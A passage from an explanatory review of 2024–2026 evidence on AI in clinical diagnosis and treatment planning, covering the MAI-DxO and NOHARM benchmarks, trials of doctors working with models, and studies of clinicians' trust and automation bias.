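o1 named diagnoses using the information available at triage, and was compared with internists. A Hoodline (2026) headline misreported this as a new AI out-triaging emergency doctors. Triage means deciding who needs care first, which o1 was not asked to do. The article itself was more careful, and warned readers against letting an algorithm run an emergency department alone.

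Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) is more accurate, but "real-world test" can also mislead. Although the records were real, the patients had already received their care and none of the second opinions reached the people treating them, so the experiment could not have affected any patient.

The headline on Harvard's own release, reprinted in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), may be the most accurate. It says AI is good enough at diagnosing complex cases to warrant clinical testing. In the release, Arjun Manrai, another senior author, says the model "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines". A commentator in Medical Brief replied that the study does not show AI to be "safe for routine clinical use". Brodeur and colleagues presumably agree, since they call the emergency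 experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials in live care.

### A system that has to ask

o1 received the facts of each case without having to look for them. Microsoft's system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, has to find them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced it, describes how Microsoft turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* puzzles into step-by-step encounters. The player, who may be a doctor or a program, starts from a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the published case never mentions, this second model invents a plausible result. Every consultation and test adds an estimated price to a running bill.

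MAI-DxO has an existing language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis and watch the cost. In the preprint, this raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) reports that Microsoft got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from the stronger underlying models. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) adds that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases. A hospital could therefore probably get much of the benefit from a general model without Microsoft's panel.

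Microsoft changed the test conditions for doctors between the preprint and the paper that *Science* published in October 2026. In the preprint's test, 21 American and British generalists had no outside help, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. For the *Science* paper, Microsoft also tested doctors who could use textbooks and online references, and added a set of more typical emergency cases. The figures for this later test come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

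| | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on the hard cases | Up to 85% | 83% |
| Doctors without references | 20% | 22% |
| Doctors with references | Not tested | 36% |
| Typical emergency cases | Not tested | MAI-DxO 80%, doctors 47% |

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft advertised that its AI system diagnosed cases correctly at more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, who were not allowed to consult reference books. When doctors could use them, the ratio fell to 2.3. That is still a large lead, but much of the original advantage came from a restriction that doctors don't face in practice.

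The doctors in the newer test still worked alone. Cases like these usually go to specialists or a team, as Сизов points out, and neither took part. The scores of 83% for MAI-DxO and 36% for the doctors therefore show that it beats a generalist working alone with a library, on cases that such a doctor seldom has to solve. Readily suspecting a rare disease also helps with these cases, because journals rarely publish hard cases that turn out to be common illnesses such as flu. In an ordinary clinic, the same habit would lead to many unnecessary tests.

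The emergency cases are better evidence for everyday care, since the system kept its lead on them. But the doctors' score of 47% is oddly low. The internists at Beth Israel scored between 50% and 79% on real records, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison (a list of five guesses is easier than a single answer). Doctors may lack something they rely on in a typed simulation. The scoring may also have required a more exact diagnosis than an emergency department normally needs.

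A cheaper configuration of MAI-DxO diagnosed 81% of the hard cases correctly for less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Such estimates are rough. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* notes that the 2025 estimates used American hospital prices and left out follow-up care and the patient's time. Leaving out follow-up care is a serious omission because a wrong diagnosis that was cheap to reach can become very expensive afterwards.

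The press covered this study somewhat better than the Harvard one. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ended its headline with "Than Real Doctors", but said in the next line that the research used simulations. On Fox Business, the summary of Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the tool as diagnosing "patients step by step", although the study involved no patients.

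### General models against medical products

If general models do this well, doctors may not need AI products made for medicine. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health in New York compared two such products with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The products were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a reference work that many doctors use. The general models did better on all three parts of the test, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*.

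In this study, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on licensing questions and 62.6% on open-ended medical conversations. Gemini scored 97.4% and 79.3% on the same two tests, and UpToDate Expert AI scored 88.4% and 61.3%, eMarketer reports. On the conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and Claude 77.0%. In the third part, clinicians rated answers to questions that physicians had asked in practice. The team also included the AI summary that appears above Google's search results in one part of the study, reasoning that every doctor has access to it (explained in heise's *Medicine*).

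The third part deserves the most weight because it comes closest to how doctors use these products. The conversations deserve less because they probably come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built, and a company's models may do particularly well on its own idea of a good answer. That advantage can't fully explain why the medical products did worse, since Gemini and Claude also beat both of them by a wide margin.

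Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, was not surprised. She explained that a general model large enough to take in material from specialist fields often does better than a smaller model made for one field. A free product that answers tens of millions of questions a month may also have to use a cheaper model than the best one on sale, though outsiders can't check this.

AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" flaws in their methods, and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The company also alleged a large undisclosed conflict of interest. That allegation deserves a response, but a conflict of interest would matter most where people judged the answers. It would be less likely to affect results on multiple-choice questions, which have a fixed answer key.

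A month later, the assistant from OpenEvidence's rival Doximity ranked first on a different benchmark, NOHARM. This result is fairly easy to reconcile with that of the *Nature Medicine* study. The simplest explanation is that the study didn't include Doximity's assistant. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists only OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI as the medical products tested.

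The tasks and scoring also differ. NOHARM counts harmful advice. A tool that keeps close to published guidelines may give less of it, but may for the same reason do badly in a conversation where graders reward follow-up questions and patient explanations. Prompts can change a ranking too. Researchers write their own instructions for a general model, whereas a finished product has the company's instructions built in. A product designed to write cited paragraphs may also do less well on multiple-choice questions.

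A ranking of named products probably stays accurate for a few months at most. OpenEvidence's 89.6% was out of date by September, when the company reported a perfect score on licensing questions with a new model. The more durable finding is that labelling a model as medical and giving it a search engine do not by themselves make its answers better than those of a good general model.

### A third of 1,046 comparisons

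A 2026 review in *Nature Medicine* seems much less favorable to language models than the evidence above. It used a language model to help sort 4,609 studies of such models in clinical medicine, and found 1,046 direct comparisons with humans among them. The models did better in 33% of these comparisons.

The age of the studies explains some of this. They appeared between January 2022 and September 2025, and about two-thirds of the models they tested were ChatGPT or other OpenAI models. Medical papers often take about a year to appear, so many of those OpenAI models must have been GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On the five treatment cases in the Harvard study, GPT-4 scored 42% and the newer o1-preview scored 89%. Models from late 2026 would very likely win a larger share of the same 1,046 comparisons.

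Humans did not necessarily win the other 67%, since that figure can include ties. At least a quarter of the studies had fewer than 30 participants or cases, and a study that small will often miss a real difference. Counting wins also gives a 20-question quiz the same weight as an experiment with hundreds of doctors. But journals and researchers may prefer striking results, which would inflate the models' share of wins.

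The paper found that the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. This fits the MAI-DxO results, where doctors' scores varied widely with the type of case and the books they could consult. A single percentage for "models against clinicians", whether 33% or 83%, is therefore not very informative.

The review is more useful for showing what researchers have chosen to study. About 40% of the 4,609 studies used simulated scenarios and 37% used exam-style tasks. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those (0.4% of all the studies) were randomised trials that followed patients forward in time.

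### What somebody else did first

The best models can now diagnose a written case at least as well as an individual doctor who reads the same text, and probably better. The result has held up on published puzzles, unpublished cases, a simulation with questions and tests, and raw hospital records. This matters because doctors often ask each other for opinions based on a chart, and a second opinion that is right more often is worth having.

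But in each of these tests, somebody had already examined the patient or written down what an examination would show. A nurse had taken the blood pressure and decided which complaints to record, and a doctor had found the abdomen tender or hadn't thought to check it. MAI-DxO could request such a finding and receive it in a clear sentence, but most patients can't describe their condition that clearly. The tests compare how well models and doctors diagnose from a record, and the scores don't reflect the work of the people who made it.

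In the emergency experiment, o1 and the doctors also read reports on scans instead of seeing the scans themselves. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies suggesting that current models reason less well about images and other non-text material, and they mention that a clinician would normally notice a patient's audible distress. A doctor who reads a transcript loses that information too, so a text-only test may understate how well doctors diagnose at the bedside.

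Detecting rare harms takes far larger samples than these. Brodeur and colleagues scored how close each list came to the correct diagnosis, but didn't count dangerous suggestions. Even if they had looked and found none in 76 patients, the true rate could have been as high as about 4%, or about 1% with none in 304 cases. At a rate of 1%, an emergency department with 200 patients a day would get dangerous suggestions for two of them on average.

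Finally, a correct diagnosis isn't always what the patient needs most. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that decisions in an emergency department are often about who is in danger, who can go home and what to do in the next few minutes. A patient in septic shock needs fluids and antibiotics before anyone can identify the bacterium. The scoring gave full marks for a correct diagnosis whether or not it would have changed the treatment, and deducted nothing for the four wrong guesses that might be listed with it. In a hospital, each of those guesses could frighten the patient or lead to a scan or biopsy.

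Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, though EconoTimes reports no start date. The study would show whether the system can get the facts without a tidy case summary, from people who are ill, worried and vague about dates. It would not show whether using the system improves care, because the system and the doctors would assess patients separately.

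## How harmful are a model's errors, and do doctors decide better with its help?

The tests of diagnosis counted right and wrong answers but didn't measure how dangerous the wrong ones were. The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), measures that danger. The paper's July 2026 revision includes a randomised study of 101 doctors who worked on the same cases with and without a model. The doctors wrote better plans with a model's help, but the best models working alone still did much better than the doctors with that help.

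### From a doctor's question to a score

The cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient and the specialist answers from the chart. Doctors now put much the same questions to models. Wu and colleagues turned the consultations into a benchmark in four steps:

1. They started with 16,399 consultations at Stanford and kept the recent ones that a specialist had answered. Three physicians picked 149 candidates in ten specialties and changed details such as exact ages and lab values, so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and a single objection removed a case. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten in each specialty.
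2. They asked eight language models for good and bad things that a doctor might do in each case. After merging duplicates they had 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. A typical one is to start a named antibiotic at a given dose for five days.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings, which makes 12,747 ratings. A doctor should take an action rated 7 or more and avoid one rated 3 or less. Leaving out a 9 or recommending a 1 is a severe error, an 8 or a 2 is moderate, and a 7 or a 3 is mild. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed.
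4. The model under test reads the case and writes a plan in its own words. Another language model picks out the actions in that plan and matches them to the list. In a check against three physicians, it agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another.

Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the specialists consider appropriate, so bad advice lowers it. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, so omissions lower it. Both measures weight actions by severity, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe.

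Suppose the specialists' list has five actions for the 74-year-old woman on warfarin who has a urinary infection, and a model recommends three of them.

| Action | Specialists' view | Weight | In the model's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an antibiotic that is safe with warfarin | Appropriate, severe harm if missed | 24 | Yes |
| Send a urine sample for culture | Appropriate, moderate harm if missed | 8 | Yes |
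| Recheck how quickly her blood clots | Appropriate, moderate harm if missed | 8 | No |
| Tell her which symptoms should bring her back | Appropriate, mild harm if missed | 1 | No |
| Order a CT scan | Inappropriate, moderate harm if done | 8 | Yes |

The three recommendations weigh 40 in total, and the two appropriate ones weigh 32, so precision is 80%. The four appropriate actions weigh 41, so recall is 32 divided by 41, or 78%. The combined score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 79%. F1 stays near the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by recommending everything. If all actions had equal weight, the same plan would score 57%.

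If the plan had left out the safe antibiotic, it would have scored zero, because NOHARM gives no credit to a plan with a severe error. NOHARM also lowers the recall score of very long answers, since a longer plan tends to cover more of the list. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied the numbers a little. They didn't base the weights on any measurement of how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

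The list of actions came from eight language models. Physicians checked it, but it may still lack sensible actions that none of the models proposed. A doctor who proposes one of these gets no credit, which probably favours models slightly when doctors take the same test.

### How often the advice could do severe harm

Advice from 28 recent models had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.6% of cases, depending on the model. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports the lowest rate, 2.9%, for LiSA, an assistant the company sells. It also gives a rate of 37% for a "do nothing" plan that Wu and colleagues included for comparison. The worst model's rate was about two-fifths lower than that, and the best model's was more than nine-tenths lower.

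AMBOSS also advertises first place on the combined score, with 86.15%, although Lazarus reported the same month that Doximity's assistant had come first. They may have used different measures or different versions of the public ranking. The discrepancy hardly matters, because Wu and colleagues mark a group of leading models whose scores are not statistically distinguishable, and 100 cases are too few for a finer ranking.

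Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Severely harmful recommendations were much rarer for nearly every model. The scoring may account for part of the high share of omissions, because it can count a step as omitted when the plan implies it without stating it. The usual advice to check what a model writes is less useful for omissions, because a doctor can look up every drug the model recommends and still miss a test it left out.

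These percentages measure how often a model's advice could cause severe harm, not how often patients are injured. A patient may escape harm because the doctor orders the missing test anyway, because the result would have been normal, or because the patient comes back in time when the symptoms get worse. The cases are also unusual. Each had puzzled a doctor enough to ask a specialist, and the researchers then looked for ones with clinical significance. Wu and colleagues describe the rates as indicators for the selected cases "rather than real-world clinical event rates". The true rate of injury is very likely lower in ordinary clinics. It could be higher in hospitals, where patients are sicker and there is less time to catch mistakes, but NOHARM has no hospital cases.

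A model's advice should also stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect what the doctor does, such as an extra item in the medical history. Scores fell on these 1,000 variants, and weaker models lost proportionally more. Some of that fall comes from the method, which takes a model's worst score across several variants. Models answer with some randomness, so the worst of ten answers would usually score below the average even if the wording never changed. The worst score still matters because a patient gets only one answer, which may be the worst one.

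Scores on other benchmarks explained a median of 53% of the variation in severe-error rates across all the models, but only 9% among the top half. Some drop is expected, because correlations weaken when the models compared are more alike. Still, a hospital choosing between two leading models can learn very little from their exam scores about which one gives more dangerous advice.

NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so a model can score well while recommending many harmless but expensive tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports a separate comparison of 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the physicians chose. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) covers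 the same work. Some of the extra spending may have been worthwhile, because the doctors may have ordered too little. But a model that avoids omissions by ordering everything would still be poor value, and NOHARM can't fully detect this.

### What 101 doctors did with a model

The first version of NOHARM compared the models with only ten internists, and the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. Those internists had no access to AI. For the revision, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified generalists from across the United States and let them use AI.

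They ran a crossover study, in which every participant works under every condition, so a strong doctor raises the scores of all conditions about equally. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two under each of these conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet search and medical reference works, without AI tools.
- **AI-assisted:** the same kind of task with a chat window to GPT-5.4, the strongest model available when the study began, and no other AI.
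- **Any resource:** whatever the doctor liked, including the chat window and products such as OpenEvidence.

The doctors produced 606 plans, 202 in each condition, which were scored the same way as the models' plans. Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Wu and colleagues call the gains "relatively minor" compared with the gap between unaided doctors and the best models.

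One reason is that many doctors barely used the model. They had access to the chat window for 404 plans but sent it a message for only 220, though in the any-resource condition some will have used another AI tool instead. When they used it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, with a median of one. Those who sent more messages did not score higher.

The doctors had volunteered through social media and mailing lists, and 47 of the 101 said they used AI often or daily, so they were not unusually wary of it. Some probably didn't consult it because they already felt sure of their plan. Doctors who used AI outscored those who did not by more than the randomised comparison suggests, but this gap is hard to interpret because doctors chose whether to use it. The users may have been more diligent, or may have had cases on which AI helped more.

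More worryingly, the researchers found from the chat transcripts that doctors who did consult GPT-5.4 left many of its recommendations out of their plans, even though specialists had rated these as important. Compared with models' errors, doctors' errors were more often failures of counselling, such as not telling a patient what to watch for, and less often mistakes about tests. In a real visit a doctor may give such advice out of habit without writing it down, so the written plans probably exaggerate the problem. That explanation is less plausible for a missing drug or referral.

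The transcripts also include some cases in which the doctor's plan contained an important action that GPT-5.4 had missed, so the doctors were not worse than the model in every respect.

OpenEvidence advertised its popularity with physicians in a July press release that names NOHARM as the study. The claim therefore comes from the any-resource condition. It describes what 101 doctors used for 202 written plans, and only some of the tools they chose were associated with higher scores.

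### Older trials and newer ones

Two earlier trials shaped much of the debate about doctors and models. Ethan Goh of Stanford, also a senior author of NOHARM, led both. Both used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the trials are out of date as evidence about models, but less so as evidence about doctors.

In the first trial, published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases and were randomly assigned to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. In the second, published in 2025, 92 doctors worked through five cases about treatment and next steps. Brodeur and colleagues later tested o1-preview on the same two sets of cases. A trial reported in September 2026 tested Prof. Valmed, a program certified for medical use in the European Union.

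| Trial | Task | Doctors with the model | Doctors without it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 (50 doctors) | Diagnosis, median score | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 (92 doctors) | Treatment and next steps, median score | 41% | 34% | 42% |
| Prof. Valmed, 2026 (82 doctors) | Rheumatology, right diagnosis ranked first | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

The small gain in the first trial could easily have been due to chance. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

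Surprisingly, doctors gained more from GPT-4 on treatment than on diagnosis, although its own lead over them was smaller. On diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided doctors, and using it raised doctors' scores by 2 points. On treatment, it scored 8 points higher, and using it raised their scores by nearly as much. This may be because doctors who have settled on a diagnosis have to admit a mistake to accept another, but can add a blood test to a plan without contradicting anything they had decided. The difference could also come from the scoring, since the two trials used different rubrics.

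Prof. Valmed, called "certified diagnostic software", is a large language model. The trial's registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes it as retrieving material before it answers. Doctors in the comparison group could use anything except a language model, according to the details on Syfrah.

The 82 doctors worked in Germany and Norway, and only about a quarter were rheumatologists. Each diagnosed three patients from published reports of rare or difficult diseases. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the doctors took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds without it. Accuracy was practically the same. When doctors could name three diagnoses, the right one appeared in 49.2% of lists with the program and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be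 due to chance.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) concludes that the program's raw ability failed to carry over into better decisions by doctors. But Prof. Valmed alone was right only a third of the time, so there was no superior ability to carry over. Doctors in both groups improved by about the same amount after consulting their tools, from 22.2% to 33.3% with the program and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary references. The fair conclusion is that this program was about as useful as a reference work on three hard cases, and much faster. That would be worth something to a busy clinic if it held up on a larger and more ordinary set of patients. (The doctors' confidence also rose well above their accuracy, a problem that belongs with the question of trust.)

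Certification evidently did not guarantee better diagnoses. The CE mark that Prof. Valmed received in March 2025 allows its sale as a medical product but does not prove that it has an advantage over a search engine.

Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Tretow and colleagues, who pooled 101 results from 42 studies that compared doctors with and without a language model. Diagnostic accuracy improved with a model by a Hedges g of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). Hedges g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If doctors' scores typically vary by 15 points around the average, a g of 0.22 is a gain of about 3 points. The average doctor with a model would outscore roughly 59% of doctors without one.

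The benefit is small, though probably real. The narrow interval describes the average across studies, and results varied a great deal between specialties and between models, so a particular hospital could see much more benefit or none. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulations. Some also date from well before the current models, so the pooled result is weak support for Yesil Science's view that technology is no longer the bottleneck.

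### Does a doctor make the model worse?

Emanuel, the Khoslas and Baker-Butler argued in *JAMA* that once AI is better than doctors, adding a doctor lowers its performance. Their most striking medical example is Goh's first trial, where GPT-4 alone scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also say that 75% of studies of algorithmic advice find algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts. NOHARM gives their claim newer and better support, because qualified doctors who read a 2026 model's good recommendations left many of them out of their plans.

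The essay treats old evidence inconsistently. According to epocrates, the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the 92% figure comes from GPT-4, which is also an older version. If age is a reason to discount studies where AI did badly, the 92% should not carry much weight either.

Other trials don't fit the rule. Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone on treatment, and Prof. Valmed did no better alone than with a doctor. In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues' *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (2025), medical students with a model outperformed both students without one and the model alone. They also took longer, 505 seconds per case against 287, which may be why they caught some of the model's mistakes. Wang, Zhang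 and colleagues pooled studies of this kind in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026). They found that people with AI "did not universally outperform" AI alone, and they call the evidence highly uncertain.

NOHARM itself contains an argument against the essay. For each case, Wu and colleagues picked out the best plan that any doctor had written, from about four plans without AI or six plans in all. Pooled in this way, the doctors' best plans matched the best single model. The knowledge needed to equal the model was therefore present among ordinary generalists, just not in any one of them. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose the best plans after seeing the scores. A patient can't consult six doctors and then keep whichever answer an examiner would have marked highest. (The model had a similar advantage, since the comparison took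 its best answer across variants of a case.)

The important actions that doctors included and GPT-5.4 missed are better evidence, because they didn't have to be chosen after the fact. A plan that kept everything the doctors and the model each got right would have beaten the model alone, but the doctors had trouble combining their own work with the model's.

How the doctors used the AI's suggestions probably matters a lot. In NOHARM, a doctor started with an empty page, and a good suggestion was lost unless the doctor copied it into the plan. A doctor who supervises an AI would more likely start with the AI's plan and edit it. Any good suggestion or mistake that the doctor overlooked would then stay in. NOHARM shows that doctors are poor at transferring advice to a blank page, but the *JAMA* argument depends largely on doctors removing correct advice from a finished plan, which the study didn't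 test.

Wu and colleagues had one model revise its own plan, passed a plan from one model to another, or had one model merge the plans of several. Adding a model did not always help, and a careless combination could do worse than a good model alone. Results improved when the strongest model wrote the final version, so a weaker model could still be useful at an earlier step.

By analogy, if models are now better than generalists at writing such plans, it may work best for the doctor to draft a plan and the model to complete it. The analogy could fail because doctors, unlike weak language models, can examine the patient and have to answer for the result. But a trial could easily include this arrangement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues have already compared ways of dividing diagnostic work between clinicians and AI in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, because earlier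 studies mostly treated AI as a tool instead of an active collaborator.

In NOHARM, a primary care doctor had seen the patient, noticed the problem and written the question, so even "AI alone" depended on a clinician, as it did in the tests of diagnosis. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models received less and less of the patient's history. Models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given the full history, and in only 13.8% when given a fifth of it. A doctor who has to question the patient may therefore add more than one who only reviews the model's answer.

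The claim that a supervising doctor makes an AI's work worse is plausible for written plans. In tests so far, individual doctors using a strong model often do worse than the model alone, mainly because they ignore good advice. It is still unknown whether the same would happen in the care of real patients.

### A trial that could settle it

A trial that only compares doctors using a model with doctors working without one can't show how the model would perform alone. The ARiSE Healthcare Network, the group behind NOHARM, says it can run randomised trials with AI alone, AI with a doctor, and a doctor alone. Such a trial would need to use the same model and instructions in both AI arms, or a difference between them might come from the prompt. It would also need real patients, whose histories someone has to take, and would have to include difficult cases in its results. Sivanathan and colleagues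 mention an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases, but that figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence reached a set threshold. Below that threshold, the diagnoses matched in 87.0% of cases.

A more efficient version would randomise only the patients for whom the model and the doctor disagree. Each would write a plan without seeing the other's. If the plans agree, the patient gets the same care either way, so the case provides no evidence about who should decide. If they differ, the trial would randomly assign the patient to the model's plan, the doctor's plan, or a plan the doctor writes after reading the model's. With disagreements in 15% of 20,000 patients, each of these three groups would have 1,000 people.

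At least at first, another doctor would have to be able to stop a plan that looked dangerous. The researchers should report every veto, since a model whose plans are vetoed is not working alone. It would make sense to begin with low-risk decisions, such as adjusting a long-term medicine. The main measure should be patients' outcomes, because a rubric that started from models' own suggestions is a poor way to choose between models and doctors. If patients did better with the model's unchanged plan than with a doctor's revision of it, the claim in *JAMA* would be right about that kind of decision.

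## What makes clinicians trust a model, and is the trust well placed?

A clinician's trust in a model is well placed if she follows its good advice and rejects its bad advice. Her accuracy alone can't show whether she does, because it can rise even while the model leads her into new mistakes. Suppose a doctor decides 100 cases, then reads a model's advice on each and may change her answer. She is right in 70 cases on her own, and the model is right in 85.

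| Doctor's first answer | Model's advice | Cases | Doctor right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 23 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 83 |

The clinician's score rises from 70 to 83 when she uses the model. But in three cases she replaces a right answer with the model's wrong one, and those three patients would have been better off if she had not used it.

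The doctor's trust in the model affects her score only in the 31 cases where exactly one of them was right. Perfect judgement in those cases would have brought her score to 93. She scored 83 because she ignored good advice seven times and followed bad advice three times. If she had copied the model every time, she would have scored 85. When a model is more accurate than the doctor, a doctor who always follows it can outscore one who judges its advice fairly well, so a high score with a model is weak evidence that the doctor is checking it.

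### When a citation seems to support the answer

Dermatologists in one experiment behaved much like this imaginary doctor. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a retrieval-based tool that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. They asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

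With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They were selective in following CORA, taking its advice 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and keeping their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always following its advice.

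Their decisions depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician took the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Clinicians can reasonably trust an answer more when a source seems to support it. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw support in the citations, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. This rule fails when a passage is about the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer. Such a passage can easily mislead even a doctor who is good at dismissing unsupported answers.

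The figures for bad advice come from only 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparent support. The 34.8% has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already accepted the answer. To test whether citations cause false reliance, researchers would have to vary them at random, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

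There was also no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone. Reconsidering can also introduce errors. The counts imply that in six of the 23 new errors, physicians changed a correct answer even though CORA agreed with it.

### Planted errors

CORA made few mistakes, so there were few chances to see how physicians responded to them. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult ordinary references and ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, but didn't have to. Half got unaltered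 suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one patient, a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal. It cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that the physicians had never seen.

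Three graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT's suggestions.

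The course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) says the training made no difference, but the trial can't show that, because everybody took the course and they might have done worse without it. The trial also had no group without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Few doctors would keep using a model that was wrong in half of its answers.

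An older experiment compared bad advice with none. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 US clinicians assess patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw systematically biased predictions from an AI that read chest X-rays, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. The AI was not a language model, but the experiment shows that bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

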